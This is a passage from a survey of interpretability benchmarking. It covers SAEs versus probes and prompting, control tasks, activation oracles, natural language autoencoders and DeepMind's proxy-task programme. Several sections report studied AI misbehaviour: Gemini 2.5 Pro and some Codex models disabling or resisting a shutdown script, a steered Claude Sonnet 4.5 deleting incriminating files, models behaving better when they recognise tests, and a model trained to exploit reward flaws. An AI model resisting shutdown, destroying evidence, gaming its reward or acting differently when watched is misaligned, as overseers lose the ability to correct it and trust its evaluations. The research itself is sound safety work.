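Prompting performed best by a wide margin on the larger model, but Gemma's developers had trained it to follow instructions, and prompts work well for requesting a topic. The comparison is less relevant to tasks that are awkward to put into a prompt. For example, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop it from recognising when it was being tested, and a prompt telling it to ignore the test would have drawn attention to the test.

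### The return of labels

*AxBench* gave researchers a reason to train steering methods on labels, because ReFT-r1 scored more than three times as high as the SAEs on steering. Wu and colleagues also released a dictionary of ReFT-r1 directions for 16,000 concepts. They described supervised dictionaries as cheaper and better than SAEs, but somebody has to name each concept in advance. They trained ReFT-r1 for both detection and steering, the two tasks the benchmark measures, and used data from the same generator as the detection test, so its score partly reflects a close fit to the benchmark.

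Defenders of SAEs replied that Wu and colleagues had used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen went further in *Steering LLMs?* and used labelled data to select the features.

Jørgensen and Hansen took their data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They recorded how often each SAE feature fired in each post and looked for features that fired in most posts with a given tag and in few other posts. They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low "output score", Arad and colleagues' estimate of how well a feature steers. They kept the 50 best matches between the remaining tags and features, tried 20 steering strengths for each, and judged the results by AxBench's method.

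They report that SAEs selected this way come close to LoRA. They claim in their title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but prompting, the simplest baseline, is still better. The result is good evidence that some SAE features affect what a model writes about. They used labels only to choose among directions that the SAE had learned without them, and the features worked surprisingly well even without the filter for steering ability.

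However, Jørgensen and Hansen tested the concepts for which an SAE had an especially good feature, whereas Wu and colleagues drew 500 from a long list. Someone who needs to steer a model towards a particular concept cannot assume that it will be among the best 50. More careful tuning of the steering strength may also explain part of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also followed the benchmark's incentives by adding labels to make SAEs competitive, although SAEs were designed to work without them.

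### Whether the winners explain anything

Prompting and fine-tuning are ordinary machine learning methods that don't require understanding a model's activations. Linear probes are a less obvious case because they read activations. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of *SAEBench*, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind results that a probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability. He thought that if such a probe beats an SAE, the task needed less interpretability than researchers had thought, which is a reason to be less optimistic about interpretability in general rather than about SAEs in particular.

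This is a fairly pure case of displacement. Smith and colleagues' linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, so nobody had gamed the score. The result showed that information about harm was easy to read from the activations, but not which concepts the model combines to recognise harm or whether it uses this information when deciding to refuse.

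The researchers found problems with SAEs that reconstruction scores had not revealed. Reconstructions lose information that matters on unfamiliar prompts, and a feature for a phrase may work only in English. Researchers can also learn from probes by examining what they respond to. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish human writing from a chatbot's, then ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most to punctuation.

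### Concepts nobody named

Defenders of SAEs have a more basic objection, which is that these tests only cover concepts people already know. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone must first think of harmful intent and label examples of it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results all come from tasks that begin with a known concept, while the recent successes come from tasks meant to discover unknown ones. For example, an auditor might use an SAE to find an unexpected characteristic that biases a model's decisions.

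A commenter on the DeepMind results gave a related reason to distrust the harmful-intent test. A model may have its own concept of harm that correlates with human labels at 0.98 but isn't identical to them. An SAE that found this concept would score below a probe trained on the human labels, even though it would represent the model's concept more accurately. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. This would be a fairer test of whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses, and it would still produce a score.

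A member of the DeepMind team replied that researchers had originally had more ambitious hopes for SAEs. They had wanted SAEs to find unknown concepts, represent them crisply and break activations down completely, and the team had tested the last two of these hopes. Marks disagreed, because he thought even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise much better. Smith and colleagues had also come to doubt that it would.

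Other evidence counts against the hope that SAEs reveal the model's own basic concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained further SAEs on the features of an SAE and found that a feature for "Einstein" breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If features have parts, the features an SAE finds depend on its size and design. Leask and colleagues think that SAEs may still be useful tools, and the discovery defence requires only that they are useful.

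#### Whether anyone can test the defence

The defence would protect SAEs from any evidence if supporters decided whether the concept had been known only after seeing the result. *Position* avoids this by defining the difference between known and unknown concepts so that anyone can check, before an experiment, whether the researcher supplies the concept or the method has to produce it.

Baselines have also done well at discovery. In a grammaticality dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one SAE feature often fired on ungrammatical sentences that annotators had labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Another feature led the researchers to notice that chatbot texts in a different dataset usually ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. They later found that logistic regression could have exposed both problems. Marks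 mentions a similar disappointment from an exercise in which teams looked for a language model's hidden objective. There, searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to SAEs.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues already knew what was wrong with the data when they examined the logistic regression, which makes a problem much easier to spot. Smith and colleagues thought they could have found their question-mark problem with simpler methods, given more time, but doubted they would have noticed it from linear probes alone.

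The grammar feature beat the trained probes on one measure, accuracy on the quarter of sentences with wrong labels. But all the methods had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels, so the feature must have been wrong more often than the probes on the remaining sentences.

A proper test of the discovery defence would have to be blind. An organiser could hide a misleading pattern in each of several datasets, then give some researchers SAE features and others the best alternative, such as a probe's most activating texts or a language model that reads the data. Both groups would have the same number of hours, and the organiser would count their correct discoveries and false alarms. Casper and colleagues ran a similar test on image classifiers with implanted faults. If the researchers with SAEs found no more than the others and were no faster, the discovery defence would be much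 weaker.

Such a test could not fully evaluate the defence, because the organiser has to think of each hidden pattern first, and an SAE might be best at finding patterns that no organiser would think of. Researchers can count the unexpected patterns that they find with SAEs and later confirm, but not the ones that every method missed.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to unexpected discoveries. He expects more from cases in which people know which concept worries them but cannot collect examples that isolate it. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed gender from a profession classifier by finding and removing the SAE features related to it. The classifier's training data always paired gender with profession, and they used no labels that separated the two. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks concedes that the task was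 easier than he had thought, but he still believes harder versions exist. Another participant doubted that people would often lack such data if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability. The two could settle this by comparing an SAE with a probe when both are given the same resources, including those spent on labels.

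## Tools trained to read a model's activations

When a linear probe detects harmful requests almost perfectly, part of its accuracy comes from the labels it was trained on. Researchers have since trained tools with far more capacity, including language models that read another model's activations and describe them in words. The more a tool can learn from its own training, the harder it is to tell whether a correct answer came from the network under study or from the tool.

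### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes for parts of speech. The probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and gave each word one of 45 tags, such as adjective or proper noun. A probe might do this well because ELMo represents parts of speech, or because the probe has learned to map each word to its usual tag.

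To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" happened to draw the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary tags from ordinary text, so a probe has to memorise them. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

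A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The extra capacity added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. A leaderboard would rank the neural network first, although its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags. When Hewitt and Liang cut the network to 10 hidden units, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points.

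Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there. The probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings, almost as high as on the second layer, but its selectivity there was 20.6.

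In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe, a prompted language model, was 74.48% accurate on random tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random tags is always due to the probe alone. If a network's activations make words easy to identify, memorising a tag for each word also becomes easier, so selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe.

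A control task is also useful only if it preserves the shortcut that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. For its controls, the paper shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, so position still predicted success. All 50 main probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

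### Matching a network to an algorithm

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is supposed to show both. Atticus Geiger and colleagues designed it to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. It was the supervised method that did best in *MIB* at locating variables.

Suppose that Juana and Kristi are at a bar and Kristi gives a mango to someone. A researcher guesses that the model stores one variable, whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and answers with the other person. DAS tests this in four steps:

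1. It converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and reserves some of them for the variable. In the original method, this conversion is roughly a rotation.
2. It runs the model on this sentence and on another in which the first person named is the giver.
3. It copies the reserved coordinates from the other sentence into this one, converts them back into activations, and lets the model finish. If the guess is right, the model should now answer "Kristi" instead of "Juana".
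4. It adjusts the conversion until the model's answers match the algorithm's on as many such swaps as possible.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on test examples after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. DAS uses the algorithm's answers to learn the conversion, so it can learn to produce those answers itself.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the conversion can be any reversible function and not just a rotation, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task. The proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, mainly that every input produces different activations at each layer and that, for every possible answer, some setting of each layer's activations produces it. A flexible enough conversion can then recognise the input from its activations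 and substitute activations that produce the required answer.

The theorem guarantees only that such a conversion exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm like the one above. With a neural network as the conversion, they reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also found good matches for the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. In a separate experiment, where the task was to compare pairs of numbers, they reached over 80% on a small network with random weights.

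Rotations were much less prone to false matches. In the largest Pythia model, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues find this pattern intuitively appealing but cannot justify preferring rotations, since a network may store some information in ways that a rotation cannot isolate. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

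The test data matter as much as the type of conversion. The perfect scores came from new sentences that reused names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested the conversion on names that were not in that set, its accuracy was low. The conversion had learned to handle a particular list of names, so its perfect scores did not show that a random network contained the algorithm in any useful sense.

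### Language models that answer questions about activations

A language model has much more capacity than any of these conversions and already contains a great deal of knowledge. In 2024, Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, in which a model reads activations and answers questions about them. They generated conversations in which hidden instructions told an assistant how to behave, for example to act like a pirate. They inserted activations from each conversation into a copy of the model and trained it to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?", using the instructions as the source of the correct answers.

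A LatentQA model, which is trained to answer questions about another model's activations, might succeed by text inversion: reconstructing the conversation from the activations and answering from the text, as any reader could. To test for this, other researchers built PersonaQA. They fine-tuned a model on invented biographies, then gave that model only a person's name, so that the answer was in its weights but not in the text. LatentQA models did not perform better than chance by a statistically significant margin.

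Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the oracles in *Activation Oracles* on more varied data. They added seven classification datasets and a task that requires no labels, predicting up to 20 tokens before or after a run of activations. They trained the oracles on activations from ordinary models and tested them on copies fine-tuned to hide something. The main baselines were an untrained copy of the model, sparse autoencoders and other tools for reading activations, and black-box methods such as having the model complete "The secret is".

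In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Oracles matched or beat such methods on all four auditing tasks, and matched or beat the best method of any kind on three. On PersonaQA, training raised the open models' accuracy from about 5% to 14%, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. This is good evidence that oracles do more than text inversion, because neither the input text nor the oracle's own weights contained the biographies. It is harder to judge how good 14% is, given that even linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

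Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles often guess wrong without indicating uncertainty, and that the test models are simpler than real ones. They identified hallucinations with an oracle, but simple prompting also worked well. An oracle's answer does not show the mechanism behind it.

The unsupervised task improved most results, but it directly rewards text inversion, which means reconstructing the input text from activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with both this task and the LatentQA conversations, and predicts that the largest future gains will come from a better unsupervised task. When Anthropic's researchers trained similar models on two or three million examples of predicting earlier text, the models sometimes tried to reproduce that text instead of answering the question.

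### Predictive concept decoders

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) limits what the reader receives to try to make its answers easier to check. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768. A decoder, a modified copy of the original model, receives only those concepts and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to select concepts useful for many questions.

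The decoder is meant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, but for most of its training it predicts the next words of web pages. It can therefore improve by getting better at continuing web text, whether or not the model would have continued it that way. Huang and colleagues also tried training it to match the model's own predictions, but got slightly worse results. After the web-text training, they fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what the model assumes about its user, with labels taken from conversations in which the model's answers consistently implied the same assumption.

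Huang and colleagues held out questions about gender and age for testing. With enough training, the decoder did about as well on these as a LatentQA model that received the full activations. With little training data, the decoder's concepts had better automated explanation scores than SAE features. With more data, its scores levelled off and SAEs with 50 active features overtook it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their objective may be too easy, and they found that the bottleneck harmed performance on some complex tasks.

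The main advantage is that a person can inspect the concepts behind an answer. A model that refused a harmful request cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability, and concepts associated with liability were active. This lead is worth testing, but the audit depends on automated descriptions of the concepts. When the model took a user to be male, the relevant concepts had descriptions such as the token "Jeff" and the name "Luis", although the user's message contained neither name.

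### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the question-and-answer labels with a reconstruction score. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short explanation. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains them to raise

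fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 0.

An explanation can do well on this score without being readable. In some early experiments, the text degenerated into nonsense while reconstruction improved, a clear case of gaming the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both models on summaries Claude wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each text. The later training is unsupervised, but it starts from Claude's guesses, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

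Reinforcement learning raised the variance explained from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, and the explanations became more informative on five tests with known answers. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. The explanations also contained many false claims about the text, and the rate hardly changed as reconstruction improved. Paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French worsened reconstruction only slightly, so the two models had probably not developed a secret code. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

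Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford paper. AI agents had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting the flaws. Without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder sometimes succeeded, while SAEs did not reliably help. But when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fake documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

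Unlike the activation oracles, the verbaliser started with knowledge of the fake paper in its own weights, because it began as a copy of the tampered model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training brought out this knowledge. An auditor may not mind where the knowledge came from, but an explanation that mentions the paper does not show that the activation encoded it. The researchers warn more generally that the verbaliser "could in principle perform inference beyond what the activation encodes". They also cannot tell which part of an activation led to an explanation.

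A study of whether Claude recognises tests without mentioning it partly addresses whether a verbaliser reads the activations or guesses from the text. The researchers suspect that the verbaliser is less able to draw its own conclusions because it receives one activation rather than the whole conversation. They also steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from recognising tests, and the verbaliser's explanations mentioned tests more often in the first case and less often in the second. Steering is a better check than rewriting prompts to seem realistic, because a verbaliser that guessed from the text would also respond to the rewriting. But steering can still change what the model writes, which would give the verbaliser some of the same clues.

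### Steinhardt's case for end-to-end training

Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on predictive concept decoders, defends this approach in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He thinks that researchers who focus on practical tasks pay too little attention to how networks combine simpler parts, while those who want to reverse-engineer whole networks may be attempting the impossible. He proposes to train AI assistants to do the interpreting, in three steps:

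1. Choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internal structure. It might have to predict the results of interventions, or find neurons whose removal turns a behaviour off.
2. Train the assistant on a large amount of data.
3. Make what it has learned available to people, by forcing it through a bottleneck or by rewarding explanations that help them.

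This gives researchers a measure of progress that improves with data and computing power. It also changes the purpose of sparse features. Steinhardt values them because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. He suggests that logical formulas might eventually work better than lists of concepts.

His argument depends on the choice of task. Training optimises the score on every example, which is far more pressure than researchers apply when they use a score to choose between finished methods. If an assistant can do the task without learning about the network's structure, training will probably produce an assistant that does it that way. Predicting web text from activations is such a task. Predicting the results of interventions is more demanding, provided that the test interventions differ from those in training.

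Even a successful assistant might understand a network without its users understanding it. Steinhardt proposes rewarding the assistant for how well people perform with its explanations, or having it make claims that people can test. He also suggests replacing the people with a language model, which would be cheaper but would add another proxy, because an explanation that helps a language model predict an answer may not help a person understand it.

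### Tests for reduction to supervised learning

Researchers can use four tests to find out whether a trained tool reads a network or has merely learned the task:

- Use a random network. As with Méloux and colleagues' sentiment probes, a score that survives did not come from the original network's training. Sutter and colleagues' flexible conversions fail this test. It can also expose text inversion, since a random network may preserve most of its input.
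- Remove the activations. Ask the same questions of a language model that has only the text, then of the tool with activations from an unrelated prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full text would probably do well on their five tests. For the fake Oxford paper, a useful control would be to give the verbaliser activations from an untampered Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned the paper, the knowledge would be coming from its own weights.
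- Shuffle the labels. Retrain the tool on random answers that preserve any likely shortcut, such as a word's identity or a position in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already train on randomised summaries to decide how strongly to insert an activation, but they use the comparison only to tune the tool.
- Ask for something new. Test the tool on names, concepts or facts that are absent from its training labels, its starting weights and the input text. Sutter and colleagues' conversions fail with new names, while activation oracles sometimes succeed with secret words.

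A tool may still be useful if it fails one of these tests. Even passing all four may not mean that it explains a mechanism. For example, an auditor who learns from an oracle that the secret word is "gold" still does not know how the model avoids saying it.

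## Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks in 2025

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. Neel Nanda and his colleagues now choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and measure their progress on concrete tasks. They often accept useful results that leave the mechanism unexplained.

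The team was disappointed with how little ambitious research had achieved, including its own. It also saw new opportunities, because recent models do things that safety researchers could previously only speculate about, such as behaving better when they notice they are being tested. The team wants reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, judged like any other approach by what it achieves on tasks.

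### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Each project needs what the team calls a North Star, a goal that, if achieved, would leave people better prepared for AGI. One example is to stop models from acting differently during tests. Researchers cannot try their methods on future models, so they choose a proxy task on a current one, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it. They judge a proxy task by whether success on it would make them believe they had made progress towards the North Star.

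Another project concerned misleading clues in training data. A capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them, and developers may be unable to remove every hint. As a proxy task, researchers tried to stop a model from learning a misleading clue present in every training example, without changing the data. Several ideas failed, but removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training worked.

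The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, including those that do not look inside the model. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation.

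This is reasonable evidence of confusion, but a firmer instruction might also have stopped a model that resisted for another reason. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion does not explain the resistance in every model.

Researchers may also explore without a task, but only for a limited time. The team aims for two weeks, then looks for a task that could confirm what it found. If it finds no such task, it recommends moving on or setting one final time limit.

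These rules come partly from regret about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 on them, initially trying to reduce their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Google DeepMind's researchers now believe they made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the post appeared, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024 and learned more once the team asked what SAEs could do. The team found that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

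Nobody can check this judgement directly, but an early test of probing would probably have given much the same answer as later ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE designs from late 2024 made only slightly better probes than those from 2023. This weakens the objection that, if the first crude SAEs had failed on a task, researchers would have blamed their quality and carried on improving reconstruction.

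### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, described in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* published with the model. Anthropic used 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 said in more than 80% of its responses that the situation looked like a test, and it took no misaligned actions.

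The researchers then selected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. One pair consisted of "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." If h₁ and h₂ are the activations at the last token of each prompt, the steering vector is

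v = h₁ − h₂

and the researchers replaced each activation h with

h − αv

at every token while the model worked through a scenario. They adjusted the strength α by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the text incoherent.

All 14 vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. With the most effective ones, it took misaligned actions in 8–9% of scenarios. Most of the others produced rates of 1–5% or zero. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had refused to delete incriminating files, but deleted them when the researchers steered it away from a prompt about testing and towards one about an ordinary conversation.

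Google DeepMind's team concludes from this that researchers could do something useful with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best despite all the effort that had gone into SAEs. Nanda went further in his talk and called the field's ambitious research useless for this purpose.

The system card's results are more favourable to SAEs. The researchers used them to discover that features for fake and fictional content had become more active on such tests during training. In a second experiment, they used another AI model to try to provoke bad behaviour over a longer conversation. The SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the vector from the pair about fictional and real scenarios stood out because each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The simple method was good enough, but the SAE feature was also among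 the most effective vectors.

### What the 8% measures

The 8% figure is an unreliable estimate of Sonnet 4.5's real rate of misalignment because it is the highest result from 14 vectors. Choosing the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the effect, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. With 8 misaligned responses out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 4% to 15%.

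The effect of steering also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned the test and never misbehaved without steering, but steering led to misaligned actions in one or a few of them. In scenarios about financial crime, steering caused no misaligned actions. On the original 100 scenarios, no vector made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11%. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that its behaviour also improved for other reasons.

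Strong steering might make any model misbehave just by damaging its reasoning. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features, which produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the SAE results had a more specific cause. It is weaker evidence for the prompt-pair results, because the random features were applied at the same strength as the other SAE features, while the strength of the prompt-pair vectors varied. Models that misbehave without steering usually reason about the action first, but Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files without doing so. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

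Google DeepMind's team names a more troublesome confounder. Perhaps Sonnet 4.5 would never have misbehaved, and the vector contained concepts related to misalignment as well as awareness of tests. The system card gives a version of this in which a vector is the average of a direction t for test awareness and a direction e for ethical behaviour:

v = (t + e) / 2

Subtracting αv then removes both αt/2 and αe/2. The model mentions tests less because it has lost some of t, and behaves worse because it has lost some of e. The measured results would be the same if the model had behaved well only because it recognised the test.

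Neither team believes this happened, but Anthropic's cannot rule it out. The prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour, and the texts that activate the SAE features do not seem to be about ethics. The financial crime scenarios offer a little more evidence. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in only 10% of them, so if steering had simply removed its ethics, it should have started to misbehave there too, and it did not. However, those scenarios may just have been less likely to elicit misbehaviour.

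#### Later models

The example was harder to reproduce on Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Tim Hua, a researcher who had run similar steering experiments on models trained to behave differently in tests, reviewed the results on the day the model was released. Steering again made the model mention tests less often, but had little effect on how often it misbehaved. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts that resembled its tests. Hua tentatively suggested that Opus relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well.

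Steering might also have left Opus aware of tests it did not mention. Hua suggested steering harder until the model stopped mentioning tests. A commenter replied that this might suppress the model's willingness to talk about a test without removing its awareness. In that case, mentions of tests would be a poor measure of awareness.

Research on smaller models supports the commenter's concern. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts in which the model was told it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. In each model's best layer, this direction separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUC above 0.7. But it hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in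 every layer of every model, and random directions reached a higher maximum correlation in four of the six models.

The correlation could not have been very high, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests far more often, so what it says may predict its activations better. When Heidari and colleagues steered the activations of four of the models towards the evaluator side, three mentioned tests more. A direction can therefore influence what a model says about tests without explaining why the model mentions them in some cases and not others.

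### Goodhart's law and tests of understanding

Google DeepMind's team accepts that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks, and chose the word "proxy" partly as a reminder that the task is not the goal. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. The team advises researchers to keep asking how they could succeed at a proxy task without making progress toward the goal, and to change the task if it no longer tracks the goal.

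The steering experiment shows how easily a proxy could mislead researchers. If a researcher searched thousands of vectors for the one that made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave most, the search would favour vectors with a large ethical component e, because removing that component also raises the score. The selected vector might reveal nothing about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. The team therefore warns researchers to optimise only for suppressing awareness, not for misalignment. Even that is not enough to identify the right vector, since many vectors stop the model from mentioning tests without changing its behaviour.

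Current models may also be misleading proxies for future ones. Prefilling is a simple technique in which researchers write the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. It works well today, but a commenter on the post argued that this may be only because current models do not recognise it, and suggested testing it on a model trained to do so. On such a model, prefilling might fall behind methods that read activations, which it now outperforms. A member of the team agreed that specially trained models are useful for testing a specific expectation like this, but preferred to study real behaviour where a good example exists.

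In response to critics who think tasks are too narrow, the team argues that a task can test understanding itself by checking a prediction derived from an explanation. The prediction should be about something other than interpretability. For example, an SAE feature that appears to represent test awareness is weak evidence, while a change in the model's behaviour after steering is stronger evidence.

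How researchers found an explanation also affects how convincing the evidence for it is. In one project, they found SAE features that seemed to indicate whether a model knew facts about a person or place. They predicted that steering with these features would make the model invent facts about things it didn't know, or claim ignorance about things it knew, and steering had both effects. This result would be weak evidence by itself, because many vectors could change how willing a model is to say "I don't know". The team finds it convincing because the researchers found the features without looking for anything related to refusal.

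The team distinguishes new methods, which researchers must compare with simpler ones, from new understanding, for which they mainly need predictions that could easily have been wrong. A correct explanation can therefore count as progress even if it doesn't beat a baseline such as a classifier. But the team thinks that most of interpretability's current contributions to safety are methods, since details about today's models may not apply to future ones. If so, most projects would still have to beat a baseline.

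### Driving research and validating it

A proxy task can guide a project from the beginning or test its conclusions at the end. In the project on misleading clues, researchers had a task early and tried different methods until one worked. Other projects start with curiosity, and researchers add a task later.

For example, two researchers studied what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared the reasoning model's predictions with those of the original model, word by word. The largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders an earlier step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the original model could continue fairly well. They inferred that it could already reconsider a step but did not do so at the right times. To test this, they had the original model write the text and used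 the reasoning model only to determine when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering experiment, prefers to use tasks as a final check. His team began that experiment because they wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. In another of his projects, the researchers wanted to know what the "Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays, is inside the model. They explored for a month or two before they found that the main direction of variation in the activations seemed to represent it. They asked only afterwards whether strengthening this direction could protect the model against jailbreaks. They might never have found the direction if they had started with such a task.

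Google DeepMind's team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful, but doubts that most researchers should copy it. The group has good judgement about what to pursue, and its early access to models that almost nobody else has examined makes it likely to find something interesting.

Using a task only at the end reduces the pressure of Goodhart's law, but it introduces another kind of selection, because the team lets researchers choose the task to suit an insight they already have. Suppose an insight is wrong, and each task has a 10% chance of appearing to confirm it. If a researcher tries ten independent tasks, the chance that at least one appears to confirm the insight is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A final check is much more convincing if researchers write down their prediction before they run each test and report the tests that failed.

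### Objections to the programme

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was the commenter who cited Newton and Darwin against demands for a visible payoff. In the discussion that followed, he distinguished engineering, which might make models safer, from science. He said science might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know beforehand that a safety method will work. He worried that pragmatic interpretability would be called engineering but end up mostly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

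Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He believes such work can greatly reduce the risk from AI, even if nobody can be certain in advance that it will. The team concedes in its post that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, but its members disagree about how much. The team expects researchers to do too much undirected research even without encouragement, because many of them enjoy it most, though it admits that what most of the field does is hard to tell.

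Ngo's historical examples are an argument against choosing research by its expected payoff, but not against testing the results. Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics, but others could check his theory's predictions. The objection therefore applies more to using tasks to choose research than to using them to validate it.

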